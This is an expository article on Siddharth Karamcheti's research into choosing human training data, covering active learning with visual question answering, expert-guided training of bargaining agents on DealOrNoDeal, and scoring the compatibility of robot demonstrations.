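# Siddharth Karamcheti's work on data quality in imitation and multi-agent learning

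## Karamcheti and the problem of choosing human data

Siddharth Karamcheti is a computer scientist who works on robot learning and human-robot interaction. He studied computer science and literary arts at Brown University, completed a PhD at Stanford University in 2025, advised by Dorsa Sadigh and Percy Liang, and has been an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology since autumn 2026. Georgia Tech lists earlier posts at Facebook AI Research, Hugging Face, the Toyota Research Institute and Walden Robotics. In *Language-Driven Learning for Interactive Robotics*, a 2025 talk at the University of Washington, Karamcheti argued that robots need both the basic tools to do a job and the ability to grow and adapt through human feedback. In Georgia Tech's *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together* (August 2026), he said that raising a robot's success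 rate from 95% to 99% takes far more data than raising it from 90% to 95%, so he would deploy the robot at 95%, with people nearby whom it can ask for help and learn from.

Karamcheti is second author on two papers from his doctoral years about which human data a learning system should collect, given that people's time is limited and some of their data helps the system while some harms it. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Minae Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) train software agents to bargain, consulting an expert about moves that are improbable under the training partner's model. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Kanishk Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) measure whether a new person's robot demonstrations fit the existing ones, and coach people to give ones that do.

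### How machines learn from people

A policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A self-parking car's policy, for example, takes in camera images and outputs a steering angle. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task through or with the robot. To teach a robot arm to load a dishwasher, someone might steer the arm through the job thirty times. A training program then adjusts the policy until its movements match the person's in the same situations.

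Imitation learning is usually a kind of supervised learning. Each training example comes with an answer treated as correct, so the learner picks up the habits of whoever wrote the answers, including the bad ones. Reinforcement learning supplies only a score, much as a beginner at darts sees where each dart lands but isn't told how the arm should have moved. A reinforcement learner can discover things its teachers never did, but it can also settle into behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

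In both cases, somebody has to decide which examples people should spend their time on. In active learning, the model chooses which examples people should label next, much as a student with one hour of tutoring brings only the problems they could not solve. A formula called an acquisition function scores every unlabelled example, often by how uncertain the model's prediction is, and people label the examples with the highest scores.

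The most influential method for querying an expert during training, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), came from robotics. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced it. A learner driver can watch a good driver for a hundred hours and still not know how to get out of a skid, because the good driver never skids. The learner needs an instructor in the car who says what to do in the situations the learner gets into. DAgger works the same way. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts on its own, and the expert records the correct action for every situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the dataset, retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle.

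This is worth the trouble because mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy trained only on demonstrations picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. One mistake can carry it into a situation that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely, so over T steps its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 50 steps, that is up to 25 mistakes, compared with an average of half a mistake if errors did not compound. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy whose extra loss grows roughly in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any single wrong action within a few steps and some available policy can match the expert in the situations that come up.

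They also tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Adding more laps driven by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

Kwon and colleagues say they use an expert oracle, a source of correct responses that a learner can query, in the spirit of DAgger. Gandhi and colleagues note that most of that line of work concerns learning from one person, while large robot datasets come from many.

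### Why more human data can be worse

DAgger relies on the expert's answers being correct and consistent, and neither is a safe assumption when a project recruits dozens of strangers to provide them.

Much training data comes from crowdworkers, who do small online jobs at a fixed price per task, which rewards speed. According to Kwon and colleagues, poor incentives in negotiation datasets lead workers to save time with short, "easy" negotiations, and anonymous people who will never meet again do not bargain as they would in real life. An agent trained on such records by supervised learning picks up the same narrow range of moves. Kwon's team relied on earlier studies for this point and did not measure it.

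Labelling projects offer more direct evidence. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, researchers paid workers $0.10 to judge the stance of five posts, which they calculated at about $8 an hour. They admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, but in the first two large batches they still found several prolific workers who labelled without reading, either at random or by a fixed rule. The team threw out the labels of anyone who matched the majority less than a quarter of the time and collected new ones. Across all posts, the share of labels that agreed with the majority then rose from 67% to 76% in one batch and from 60% to 72% in the other. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the rule removes the people who disagree. Perhaps the more useful finding is that the approval rate failed as a filter, which the researchers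 attributed to employers who hesitate to reject bad work for fear of bad reviews. *SLVMEval* (2026), a project in which workers compared pairs of long videos, excluded 227 people after checks for abnormally fast answers and for errors on cases where almost everyone else agreed.

Careful people cause a different problem when they do the same task in different ways. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of picking up a nut to place it on a peg. One person moves the robot arm across and then down, and another moves it down and then across. Both routes work, and neither person is aware of having made a choice. Gandhi's team calls such differences heterogeneity, to distinguish them from suboptimality, where a demonstration does the task poorly. Heterogeneity does harm when a policy that has already learned one route is retrained with a few demonstrations of the other. The retrained policy follows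 the first route for most of the movement but copies the second in a small set of situations, sometimes with catastrophic results.

More data does not reliably make up for this. Gandhi's team cites an earlier comparison by Mandlekar and colleagues, in which policies trained on one proficient person's demonstrations succeeded more often than policies trained on a significantly larger set from people of mixed skill. That comparison does not separate the two problems, because the extra people were often worse at the task as well as different.

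### "Mind Your Outliers!"

If much of the data is redundant or bad, active learning, in which the model is used to select the examples it needs, seems like a natural remedy. Karamcheti had tested this approach as first author of a paper on visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compared seven active learning methods with a baseline of random selection, which the paper counts as an eighth method. Some of the seven select examples on which the model has low confidence, one selects examples on which slightly altered copies of the model disagree, and three select examples unlike those already in the training set.

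The team ran these methods with five models on four datasets. The two large ones were VQA-2, with about 411,000 training questions and 3,130 possible answers, and GQA, with 943,000 questions and 1,842 answers. The other two were small subsets of VQA-2, about sports and food, with 20 possible answers each. The team built these to check whether the number of possible answers was to blame. Every run began with labels for between 5% and 50% of the pool. The method then selected more questions to label, in batches of a tenth of the pool, and the team retrained the model after each batch. The datasets already contained the answers, so the program supplied these labels without human involvement.

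None of the seven methods reliably beat random choice, and some did worse. The one exception was a low-confidence method that did slightly better on the two small datasets when paired with an older type of network, but that network also had the most erratic training results of the five. The team did not run the diversity methods with the largest model because they needed too much compute. The team also found that on VQA-2, a model that had seen half of the training questions gained only 2% in accuracy from seeing the other half.

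To find out why, they turned to a tool that Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, had introduced a year earlier. A dataset map places every training example on a plane according to how the model's handling of it changes during training. Training passes over the data E times, and after each pass the program notes the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer. Two numbers summarize the record:

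- confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E, the average of those probabilities
- variability = the standard deviation of the same probabilities

If a model gives a question's correct answer probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 over four training passes, the question has confidence 0.93 and variability 0.03, and the model learned it early. A question with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 has confidence 0.55 and variability 0.30, so the model keeps changing its answer. A question with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10 has confidence 0.08 and variability 0.03, and the model got it wrong on every pass.

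On the visual question answering maps, 25–30% of the examples lay in that last region. Swayamdipta and colleagues had found that such examples in other datasets were often labelling errors, but Karamcheti and colleagues found few labelling errors here. They drew 100 hard examples at random from VQA-2 and from GQA and sorted every one into a recognizable group. In VQA-2, the questions required the model to read text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") or to know something the picture did not contain, such as the meaning of a symbol. In GQA, the questions were ambiguous ("What is on the shelf?", with several objects on it) or needed several steps of reasoning. Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers, meaning examples that differ from the rest of the data but resemble one another.

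All seven methods tended to favor examples the model could not learn. The uncertainty methods ranked these examples high because the model was unsure about them. The diversity methods chose them because they looked unlike the training set, and kept choosing them because the model never learned to represent them properly. The active methods spent their early requests largely on examples with confidence below 0.25 and moved to easier ones only as the supply ran down. Random selection took hard and easy examples in proportion, so it reached the learnable ones sooner. Uncertainty scores can't separate informative examples from unlearnable ones because they are high for both.

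To test this explanation, the team ranked the pool by confidence multiplied by variability, deleted the lowest-ranked examples and ran active learning again. With half the pool gone, active methods needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. Deleting a quarter helped less, and deleting a tenth helped less still. Some of the gain may have come from removing redundant examples rather than outliers. If outliers make up at most 30% of the pool, deleting half of it also removes many ordinary examples, and a question the model learned at once can rank low too because its variability is low. The procedure cannot reduce the labelling needed, because drawing the map requires the answers to every question in the pool. The paper presents it only as a diagnostic tool.

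Whether an example is unlearnable also depends on the model and the dataset. A question about the word on a car is unlearnable only for a model that cannot read, while "What is on the shelf?" is ambiguous for any model. Hard examples were useful on WinoGrande, a set of sentence puzzles with rigorously checked labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest-to-learn third of the data, and it scored 77.9%, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on a random third.

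Later work has borne out parts of the 2021 result. In *Smart Cuts*, Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025) trained models to spot security flaws in code and got better results from 70%, 80% and 40% of three standard datasets than from the full datasets. They also avoided the need for a fully labelled pool by drawing the map on a smaller labelled set, then discarding new candidates that resembled its hard-to-learn examples before anyone labelled them. On one dataset this raised F1, a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms, by 8% or 33% over ordinary active learning, depending on the selection method.

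Random choice has also held up when language models are trained on preferences between pairs of answers. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty-based selection brought little or no gain in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest another cause, that the model's own candidate answers are informative enough for almost any sample to work. They tested only one selection method, and it did protect one fragile model from occasional collapses in general ability. Selection fares better when it can draw on the answers from the start. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), a vision-language model trained on a selected 70% of its labelled data beat one trained on a random 70% on most benchmarks.

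A robot that asks for help can't see the answers in advance, so it has to judge from its own uncertainty. A Carnegie Mellon University thesis announcement, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, reports that this uncertainty only partly matches people's judgement of when a robot needs help. The papers Karamcheti wrote with Kwon and Gandhi both use a signal of this type. The negotiation method looks for moves to which a model assigns low probability. The robot method measures how much several policies disagree, then plots the result on a map based partly on the ones above.

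## Asking an expert about unfamiliar negotiating moves

Kwon and colleagues trained their agents to play DealOrNoDeal, a bargaining game that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deal or No Deal?* Two players divide a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the three kinds of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them. A ball might be worth 4 points to one player and 1 to the other, so a trade can often benefit both. After bargaining, each player states the final division. If their statements match, each scores the value of the items they received; otherwise both score zero. Lewis's team collected 5,808 bargaining conversations from crowdworkers, paying $0.15 per game and a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score.

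The crowdworkers typed ordinary sentences, but Kwon's agents exchange only five kinds of move, called coarse dialogue acts: *propose* a division, *insist* on one, *agree*, *disagree* and *end*. The idea comes from *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Earlier agents had learned strategy and wording together, and when researchers rewarded them for their scores, their sentences often became ungrammatical or repetitive. He and Chen's team therefore reduced an offer such as "How about 150?" to propose(150), trained a model to choose the next act, and left the wording to a separate component, which Kwon's team omitted.

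### Why agents become passive or aggressive

A supervised agent learns to predict the next act in human conversations from the acts so far and the player's private values. Lewis's team found that agents trained this way were "overly willing to compromise". This is partly because there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to counter it. If people accept 30% of the time and spread the other 70% evenly over ten different counteroffers, accepting is still the most likely single reply. Poor data makes this worse, because crowdworkers in a hurry agree quickly.

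Reinforcement learning starts with two copies of the supervised model. The learner, which Kwon's team calls Alice, keeps changing, while the partner, Bob, stays fixed. After each negotiation, the training program assigns a reward to every move Alice made:

R(xₜ) = γᵀ⁻ᵗ (r − μ)

Here r is Alice's score, μ is the running average of past scores, T is the length of the negotiation, and γ is a discount factor that gives later moves more weight. If Alice scores above the running average, the update makes her moves in that negotiation more likely.

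Researchers kept Bob fixed because it made training stable. When Lewis's team updated both models, the agents drifted away from human language. But a fixed Bob has learned from a narrow set of conversations and has no sensible response to moves outside that set. If Alice repeats an unfair demand and Bob eventually gives in, Alice learns to repeat unfair demands.

Lewis's results fit this account, although the team did not set out to test it. Their reinforcement-learning agent averaged 7.1 points to the fixed supervised model's 4.2 and reached agreement in 89.9% of negotiations. Against people, it averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0 and reached agreement in only 67.3% of negotiations, compared with 76.5% for the supervised agent.

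A common compromise is to alternate reinforcement learning with further supervised training on the human conversations. This keeps Alice from drifting too far, but it also reinforces any passivity in those conversations.

### Teaching the practice partner

Kwon's method keeps training Bob too, using an expert oracle:

1. Alice negotiates with Bob and learns from the scores by reinforcement learning.
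2. The program gives every negotiation a score for move novelty, meaning how improbable Alice's moves were under Bob's model.
3. It selects the 500 most novel negotiations.
4. In each of these, the expert takes Bob's place, with Bob's private values and the conversation so far, and negotiates with Alice to the end.
5. The program adds the resulting conversations to the dataset and retrains Bob on all of it.
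6. Alice continues training against the new Bob.

The novelty score of negotiation n depends on Alice's single least likely move:

sₙ = minₜ log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, c)

Here p is the probability under Bob's current model, xₜ is Alice's move at turn t, and c is the item counts together with Alice's private values. A lower score means a more novel negotiation. Suppose Bob's model gives Alice's three moves probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.02. The score is log 0.02, or about −3.9. A negotiation with probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15 scores about −1.9, so the program would select the first because of its one surprising move, even though its other moves were more predictable. Because c includes Alice's values, which Bob cannot see while bargaining, the score measures how likely Bob's model would be to make the same move in Alice's position.

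Here the expert corrects the learner's opponent, rather than the learner as in DAgger. If Alice badgers, the retrained Bob should disagree or end the conversation, so badgering should stop working. If Alice finds a good trade, Bob should accept it.

### Efficient deals and fair deals

Kwon's team wanted agents that pursue their own interest and also reach Pareto-optimal deals, in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. They measured self-interest by advantage, which is Alice's score minus the partner's, averaged over negotiations. They measured compromise by the share of agreed deals that were Pareto-optimal and the share of negotiations that ended in agreement.

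One of the paper's sample negotiations shows how these measures work. The pool holds one book, three hats and one ball. The book is worth 3 points to both Alice and Bob, who is played here by the expert. Each hat is worth 1 point to Alice and 2 to Bob, and the ball is worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob.

| How Alice was trained | Alice's share | Bob's share | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
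| Kwon's method | book, two hats, ball | one hat | 9 | 2 |
| Mixed method | book, ball | three hats | 7 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | no deal | no deal | 0 | 0 |

With Kwon's method, Alice opened by asking for the book, one hat and the ball. Bob countered by asking for the book and two hats. Alice then raised her demand to two hats, and Bob agreed. The agent trained only by reinforcement learning kept asking for the entire pool until the negotiation failed.

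Both completed deals are Pareto-optimal. In the 9–2 deal, Alice gives up one hat, worth 1 point. Any other concession would lower Alice's score by at least 2 points, and taking the hat back would leave Bob with nothing. In the 7–6 deal, Alice gives up items worth 3 points. The only other way to give up exactly 3 points is to hand over the book, which would give Bob 3 points instead of 6. If Alice gave up less, Bob could get at most 4.

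So the measure does not distinguish a lopsided deal from a balanced one, although Kwon's team describes higher scores as a sign of "more equitable and compromising negotiations". If Bob had accepted the demand for the entire pool, even that deal would have counted as Pareto-optimal, because he could gain only at Alice's expense.

Other standards do distinguish the two deals. The 7–6 deal has a joint score of 13, the highest possible here, and the 9–2 deal has a joint score of 11. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) also look for deals that are envy-free, meaning that neither player would prefer the other's share. The 7–6 deal is envy-free, but the 9–2 deal is not, because Alice's share would be worth 8 points to Bob, who received 2.

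Kwon's team reported that their method reached the best possible joint score in 4% of negotiations, compared with 3% for reinforcement learning, 6% for the mixed method and 7% for supervised learning. The two players scored the same number of points in 5% of negotiations with the new method, 4% with reinforcement learning, 7% with the mixed method and 8% with supervised learning. On both measures, the new method was closer to the aggressive reinforcement learning agent than to the two compliant agents.

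Advantage can also be misleading. A failed negotiation counts as 0–0, so an agent that usually loses can raise its average advantage by refusing to deal.

### Results with a simulated partner and with people

To imitate a poor crowdsourced dataset, Kwon's team selected only the conversations in which fewer than half of the acts were unique. *Agree* acts made up a much larger share of this subset than of the full dataset. The team trained all the agents using this subset, repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, and tested the agents against the expert.

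The supervised agent had a poor advantage but a high share of Pareto-optimal deals. Reinforcement learning produced the highest advantage and the lowest rates of agreement and Pareto-optimality. The mixed agent compromised often and had a low advantage. Kwon's method had a high advantage, though below that of reinforcement learning, and produced more agreements and more Pareto-optimal deals than reinforcement learning did. The team also varied how often the mixed method switched to supervised training. Some schedules produced more Pareto-optimal deals than Kwon's method, but those agents had poor advantages.

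Changes in Bob help explain the result. For roughly the first four rounds of training, the retrained Bob made more Pareto-optimal deals than the fixed Bob, and Alice improved along with it. Bob's performance then declined. Early on, Alice's novel moves came near the start of a negotiation, so the expert played most of the remaining negotiation. As Bob became familiar with Alice's moves, the expert contributed less to each conversation.

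The team then recruited 101 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person negotiated with all the agents in random order. As in simulation, the new method had a higher advantage than the mixed method and made more Pareto-optimal deals than reinforcement learning.

But every agent, including the expert, had a negative advantage, so on average people outscored all of them. Kwon's team suggests that people bargain more aggressively than the crowdsourced conversations indicate. An agent that refused every deal would have had an advantage of zero, the best in the study.

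The survey answers are hard to reconcile with the measurements and with one another. Participants rated the new agent and the mixed agent as the most fair and effective, and most wanted these two to represent them in a similar negotiation. They also rated the new agent as the biggest pushover and the easiest opponent, and did not consider it an expert negotiator. Its moves were the most novel by the team's measure, yet participants found its strategy less novel than those of the mixed and reinforcement-learning agents. Kwon's team acknowledges these conflicts and proposes to look for more reliable ways of evaluating interactive agents. The measure and the participants may disagree about novelty because a move that is improbable under a model trained on repetitive conversations can still seem ordinary to a person.

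### How much the expert and the novelty score contributed

Nobody annotated negotiations during training, although the paper presents the method as a way of learning from people. The expert was a supervised model trained on the full DealOrNoDeal dataset, so the new method had indirect access to good data that the baselines were not trained on. The expert was also the test partner in the simulations, which means Alice was tested against the same model that Bob, her training partner, had learned from.

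Kwon's team replies that they used the full dataset only to simulate a human expert, and that a real project might have no such dataset. They estimate that an annotation takes less than a minute, so 50 people could provide 500 in about ten minutes. Using human experts therefore seems practical, but the estimate doesn't show what Alice would learn from them. Since people bargained harder than the simulated expert, their annotations might well have made Bob tougher.

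The same caution applies to the claim that Alice can learn from no data, because the expert still relied on the entire human dataset. Alice and Bob began this experiment with random settings. Under reinforcement learning alone, Alice hardly changed and kept proposing deals that favored Bob. With the expert's help, Alice made better proposals, and conversations lasted 12 turns on average instead of 5.9.

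A fairer test of move novelty compares it with giving the expert the same number of randomly chosen negotiations. Starting from random settings, novelty selection beat random selection on advantage, and also beat two standard active learning scores. When the team started from better datasets, with cutoffs of 65% and 78% unique acts instead of 50%, random selection did better than novelty selection both times. Karamcheti's visual question answering study had a similar result, though there the cause was unlearnable questions.

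Kwon's team offers a different explanation. They argue that when Alice already resembles the expert, unusual negotiations are less likely to be Pareto-optimal, so selecting them adds worse examples to Bob's data. As evidence, they report that the average advantage in the expert's first set of annotated negotiations was −2.24 with the poorest starting data, −1.12 with the 65% dataset and −0.94 with the 78% dataset. Advantage measures who came out ahead, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the deals were efficient. The explanation is plausible, but a project would still need to know how poor its data is before it could tell whether novelty selection is worth using.

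Alice could also learn from the expert's conversations directly instead of only through Bob. When the team trained both agents on these conversations, Alice had a lower advantage but made more Pareto-optimal deals than when only Bob was trained on them. Her advantage was still higher than with the mixed method, and she still made more Pareto-optimal deals than with reinforcement learning. The benefit seems to come largely from the expert's conversations, while the choice of which agents to train on them shifts the balance between self-interest and compromise.

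Finally, Kwon's team tested whether a better reward could replace the expert. They added 1 point to Alice's reward whenever a deal was Pareto-optimal, and in a second version they first scaled her score down to between 0 and 1. Agreement improved, but the share of Pareto-optimal deals fell. They suspect that an all-or-nothing bonus gives too little guidance, and acknowledge that careful tuning might work better. Two attempts are weak evidence that human help is better than reward design in general.

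Hua and colleagues later used a smoother reward on the same game. It depends only on the agent's own score and rises most steeply around the best score available from a deal that is both Pareto-optimal and envy-free. In the example above, that score is 7. Alice's reward would be about 0.60 for the 7–6 deal and 0.89 for the 9–2 deal, so she would still be rewarded more for the lopsided deal. Training with this reward raised the average result of a 4-billion-parameter language model from 0.583 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of negotiations, compared with 4.5% for a version trained by imitation. Before training, the model often gave in after a single rejection, and in one negotiation it accepted a book that was worth nothing to it.

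### Passive and aggressive language models

Imitation can also produce an aggressive negotiator, and reinforcement learning a passive one, as Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They trained two language models to haggle over the price of a single item, first by imitating conversations that a stronger model had held with itself, then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 as a fixed partner.

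After imitation training, the models held out for better terms. Their share of the available gain rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, but the larger model, when selling to GPT-4.1, closed only 49.3% of the possible deals, down from 97.3%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.0%, while the model's share of the gain fell to 40.2%, about where it had been before any training. Bergemann's team blames the reward, which gave nothing extra for walking away from a bad deal, so closing almost any deal looked at least as good as refusing. The imitation result is consistent with Kwon's view that supervised agents pick up the habits in their data, since these demonstrations came from a tougher bargainer.

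Aggression did appear when *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a buyer against a fixed seller. The buyer learned to open with very low offers, and at first the seller repeatedly walked away. With more training, the buyer raised its offers, then lowered them again while keeping the seller engaged. On products it had not seen, it closed 92% of deals and captured 84% of the available gain in them. This required neither retraining the seller nor consulting an expert. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller not used in training, the buyer still earned more than any other model tested, but it closed only 75% of deals, compared with 91% for an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer.

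## Measuring whether a new person's demonstrations fit

In the negotiation method, an improbable move was a reason to consult an expert. Gandhi and colleagues treat an improbable action as a warning sign, but only in situations the robot already knows. They test whether a second person's demonstrations will improve or worsen a base policy trained on one person's demonstrations.

Heterogeneity and suboptimality describe the demonstrations themselves, but incompatibility also depends on the base policy. New demonstrations are incompatible if retraining on them makes the policy succeed less often. In the nut-on-peg task, even a flawless demonstration that moves down and then across may harm a policy that learned to go across first, though it may help one that learned to go down first.

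A few conflicting demonstrations can make a policy much worse because training minimizes the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrated ones. Suppose one person's 30 demonstrations begin by moving across and a second person's 10 begin by moving down. At the starting position, the prediction with the smallest average error is three parts across and one part down, a diagonal that nobody demonstrated. Moving diagonally can take the arm to a low position that only the second person visited. There the policy has only that person's actions to copy, so it switches strategy midway and may knock the nut aside instead of coming down on it.

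### One operator against six

The comparison Gandhi's team cites, between one proficient person and a larger group of mixed skill, comes from robomimic, a collection of robot tasks and demonstrations. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task. Six operators, including the first, gave 50 each for a second set of 300. Two of the six were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced.

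A plain imitation policy placed a square nut on a peg in 78.7% of trials after learning from the one operator and 52.7% after learning from the six. The gap was smaller for a recurrent policy, which also uses earlier observations and succeeded in 84.0% and 78.0% of trials, respectively.

Much of the difference came from skill. With 100 demonstrations from the two best of the six, the plain policy succeeded in 58.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the two worst. Adding the worst pair's demonstrations to the best pair's lowered the plain policy's success rate to 46.7% but raised the recurrent policy's from 66.0% to 73.3%. So whether a demonstration does harm depends on both the person who gave it and the type of policy that learns from it.

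### The compatibility score

The surest test of compatibility is to retrain the policy on the new demonstrations and count its successes, but this is slow and gives only one result for the whole batch. Gandhi's team wanted to score each recorded action without retraining.

They train an ensemble of five networks on the base demonstrations. State novelty is the standard deviation of the five predicted actions. The networks tend to agree in situations that the base demonstrations cover well and to disagree elsewhere. The team also computes an error e, the squared difference between the action the base policy predicts and the action the new person took. The compatibility score M is then:

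- M = 1 − min(e / λ, 1), if the state's novelty is below η
- M = 1, otherwise

Here λ is the error at which an action becomes completely incompatible, and η is the novelty at which a state stops counting as familiar. For the square-nut task, the team set λ to 0.4 and η to 0.05. In a familiar state, an action with an error of 0.1 scores 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75, and an action with an error of 0.5 scores 0. In a state with a novelty of 0.08, any action scores 1.

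In familiar states, the new person's actions should roughly match what the base policy would do. In novel states, the base policy's predictions are unreliable, so the formula counts any action as useful new information. When the team plotted likelihood against novelty, as in a dataset map, the incompatible operators took many more unlikely actions in familiar states.

### Filtering demonstrations already collected

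The team tested the score on three simulated tasks, which were the square nut task, a similar one with a round nut, and one in which the robot opens a drawer and places a hammer inside. The base policies learned from 50, 30 and 25 demonstrations respectively. The team then added 50, 10 or 5 demonstrations from one operator at a time and retrained, either on all the data or after removing the actions the score marked as incompatible. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

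| Source of added data | Square Nut, all | Square Nut, filtered | Round Nut, all | Round Nut, filtered | Hammer, all | Hammer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 38.7 | – | 13.3 | – | 24.7 | – |
| Operator 1 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Operator 2 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| Operator 3 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Operator 4 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

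On the two nut tasks, Operator 1 is the person who gave the base demonstrations. Adding more of that person's data raised the square-nut policy's success rate from 38.7% to 54.3%, while adding the same amount from Operator 4 lowered it to 27.3%. Filtering Operator 4's data brought the rate back up to 37.3%. Filtering also improved the result with Operator 1's data, which suggests the score detects slips and inconsistencies as well as differences in style.

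Filtering raised the success rate in ten of the twelve cases, though some gains were small next to the variation between training runs. With Operator 1's round-nut data, for example, the increase was 5.3 points and the standard deviations were about 12. The paper doesn't compare filtering by the score with deleting the same number of actions at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing which actions to delete.

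The hammer results contradict the claim by Gandhi's team that filtered data produce performance "at least as good, if not much better than the base policy". After filtering, the policies trained with data from Operators 3 and 4 succeeded in 12.0% and 4.0% of trials, against 24.7% for the base policy. Discarding those ten demonstrations would have worked better. Even on the nut tasks, filtering Operator 4's data did no better than leaving it out. Filtering may have failed on the hammer task because 25 base demonstrations left much of the task unfamiliar, and the formula accepts everything in unfamiliar states, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

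The team also tested whether a different type of policy would remove the need for filtering. A mixture-density network can represent several actions for the same situation, so in principle it needn't average the two routes. They gave it two components, one per operator, but it generally did worse than the ensemble. Operator 4's square-nut data still cut its success rate from 23.3% to 10.0%. Its uncertainty estimates also tended towards a constant, which made them useless for measuring novelty.

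Recurrent policies did about as well as the ensemble overall but had the same problem. On the square nut, data from Operators 2, 3 and 4 each reduced their success rate from 30.7% to between 10% and 11%. Operator 3's hammer data was an exception, raising the recurrent policy's success rate from 43.3% to 48.0% even though it cut the ensemble's to 8.0%. Mixed data hurt Robomimic's recurrent policies much less, perhaps because they learned from 300 demonstrations at once instead of 100 or fewer.

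### Cases the score gets wrong

Suppose the base demonstrator always grips the nut by its edge, where it often slips, and a newcomer grips it by the handle. The five networks all predict the edge grip, so the state counts as familiar, and the newcomer's better grip scores 0. The formula measures agreement with the first person, whose data may be a poor standard. The square-nut base policy, for instance, failed in more than six trials out of ten. Gandhi's team call their reliance on that data their biggest assumption. Their example is a robot that first learns to pour cereal before milk and then steers every later teacher towards doing the same.

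The opposite mistake occurs in unfamiliar states. If someone knocks the nut into a corner that no base demonstration reached and then moves the arm aimlessly, every one of those actions scores 1. The switch between the two rules is also abrupt. With the square-nut thresholds, an action with an error of 0.5 scores 0 at a novelty of 0.049 and 1 at a novelty of 0.05.

The formula can penalize even the base demonstrator. If that person went across half the time and down the other half, all five networks might predict the same diagonal. The formula would then classify the state as familiar and both of the person's routes as errors.

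Finally, someone has to set the thresholds. The team set them by comparing the base demonstrations with one demonstration known to be compatible and one known to be incompatible. On a new task, researchers would have to identify the incompatible demonstration by eye or by retraining, and the score was meant to avoid retraining.

### Scoring without a base demonstrator

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, asked what makes a whole dataset good, with no one person as the standard. Their answer was that good data keep the policy in situations resembling those it has learned from. They proved that the gap between the situations a policy reaches and those the expert reaches is at most

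(1/H) Σₜ (H − t) dₜ

where H is the number of steps in the task and dₜ is the average difference between the policy's and the expert's choices at step t, in the situations the policy reaches. In a task of 100 steps, a difference at step 0 has a weight of 1 and a difference at step 90 has a weight of 0.1, because an early mistake has more time to compound.

Belkhale's team showed that the source of variety in states matters. Researchers had often tried to collect as wide a variety as possible. The team added random noise either to a scripted demonstrator's actions or to the robot's surroundings, in amounts that produced a similar range of states. With few demonstrations, noise in the actions hurt the policy much more because it obscured the demonstrator's intended actions.

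Consistency was hard to measure, however. When the team calculated how much actions varied between similar states in robomimic's square-nut data, the two worst operators had the lowest variance, 0.061, and a policy trained on their data succeeded in only 2% of trials. Data from a single experienced operator had a variance of 0.073, and a policy trained on it succeeded in 58%. The team had seen the poor operators grasp the nut in several places, and suspects that a measure based on single moments missed this. Gandhi's score is also based on one action at a time, so it may have a similar weakness.

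Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed a measure called DemInf that combines variety and consistency. Mutual information is the amount that knowing the state S reveals about the action A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the overall variety of actions, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Suppose a robot moves left half the time and right half the time. The mutual information is 1 bit if the robot's position always determines the direction, and 0 if the demonstrators choose at random. It is also 0 if they always move the robot left, so a dataset cannot score well just by repeating one action.

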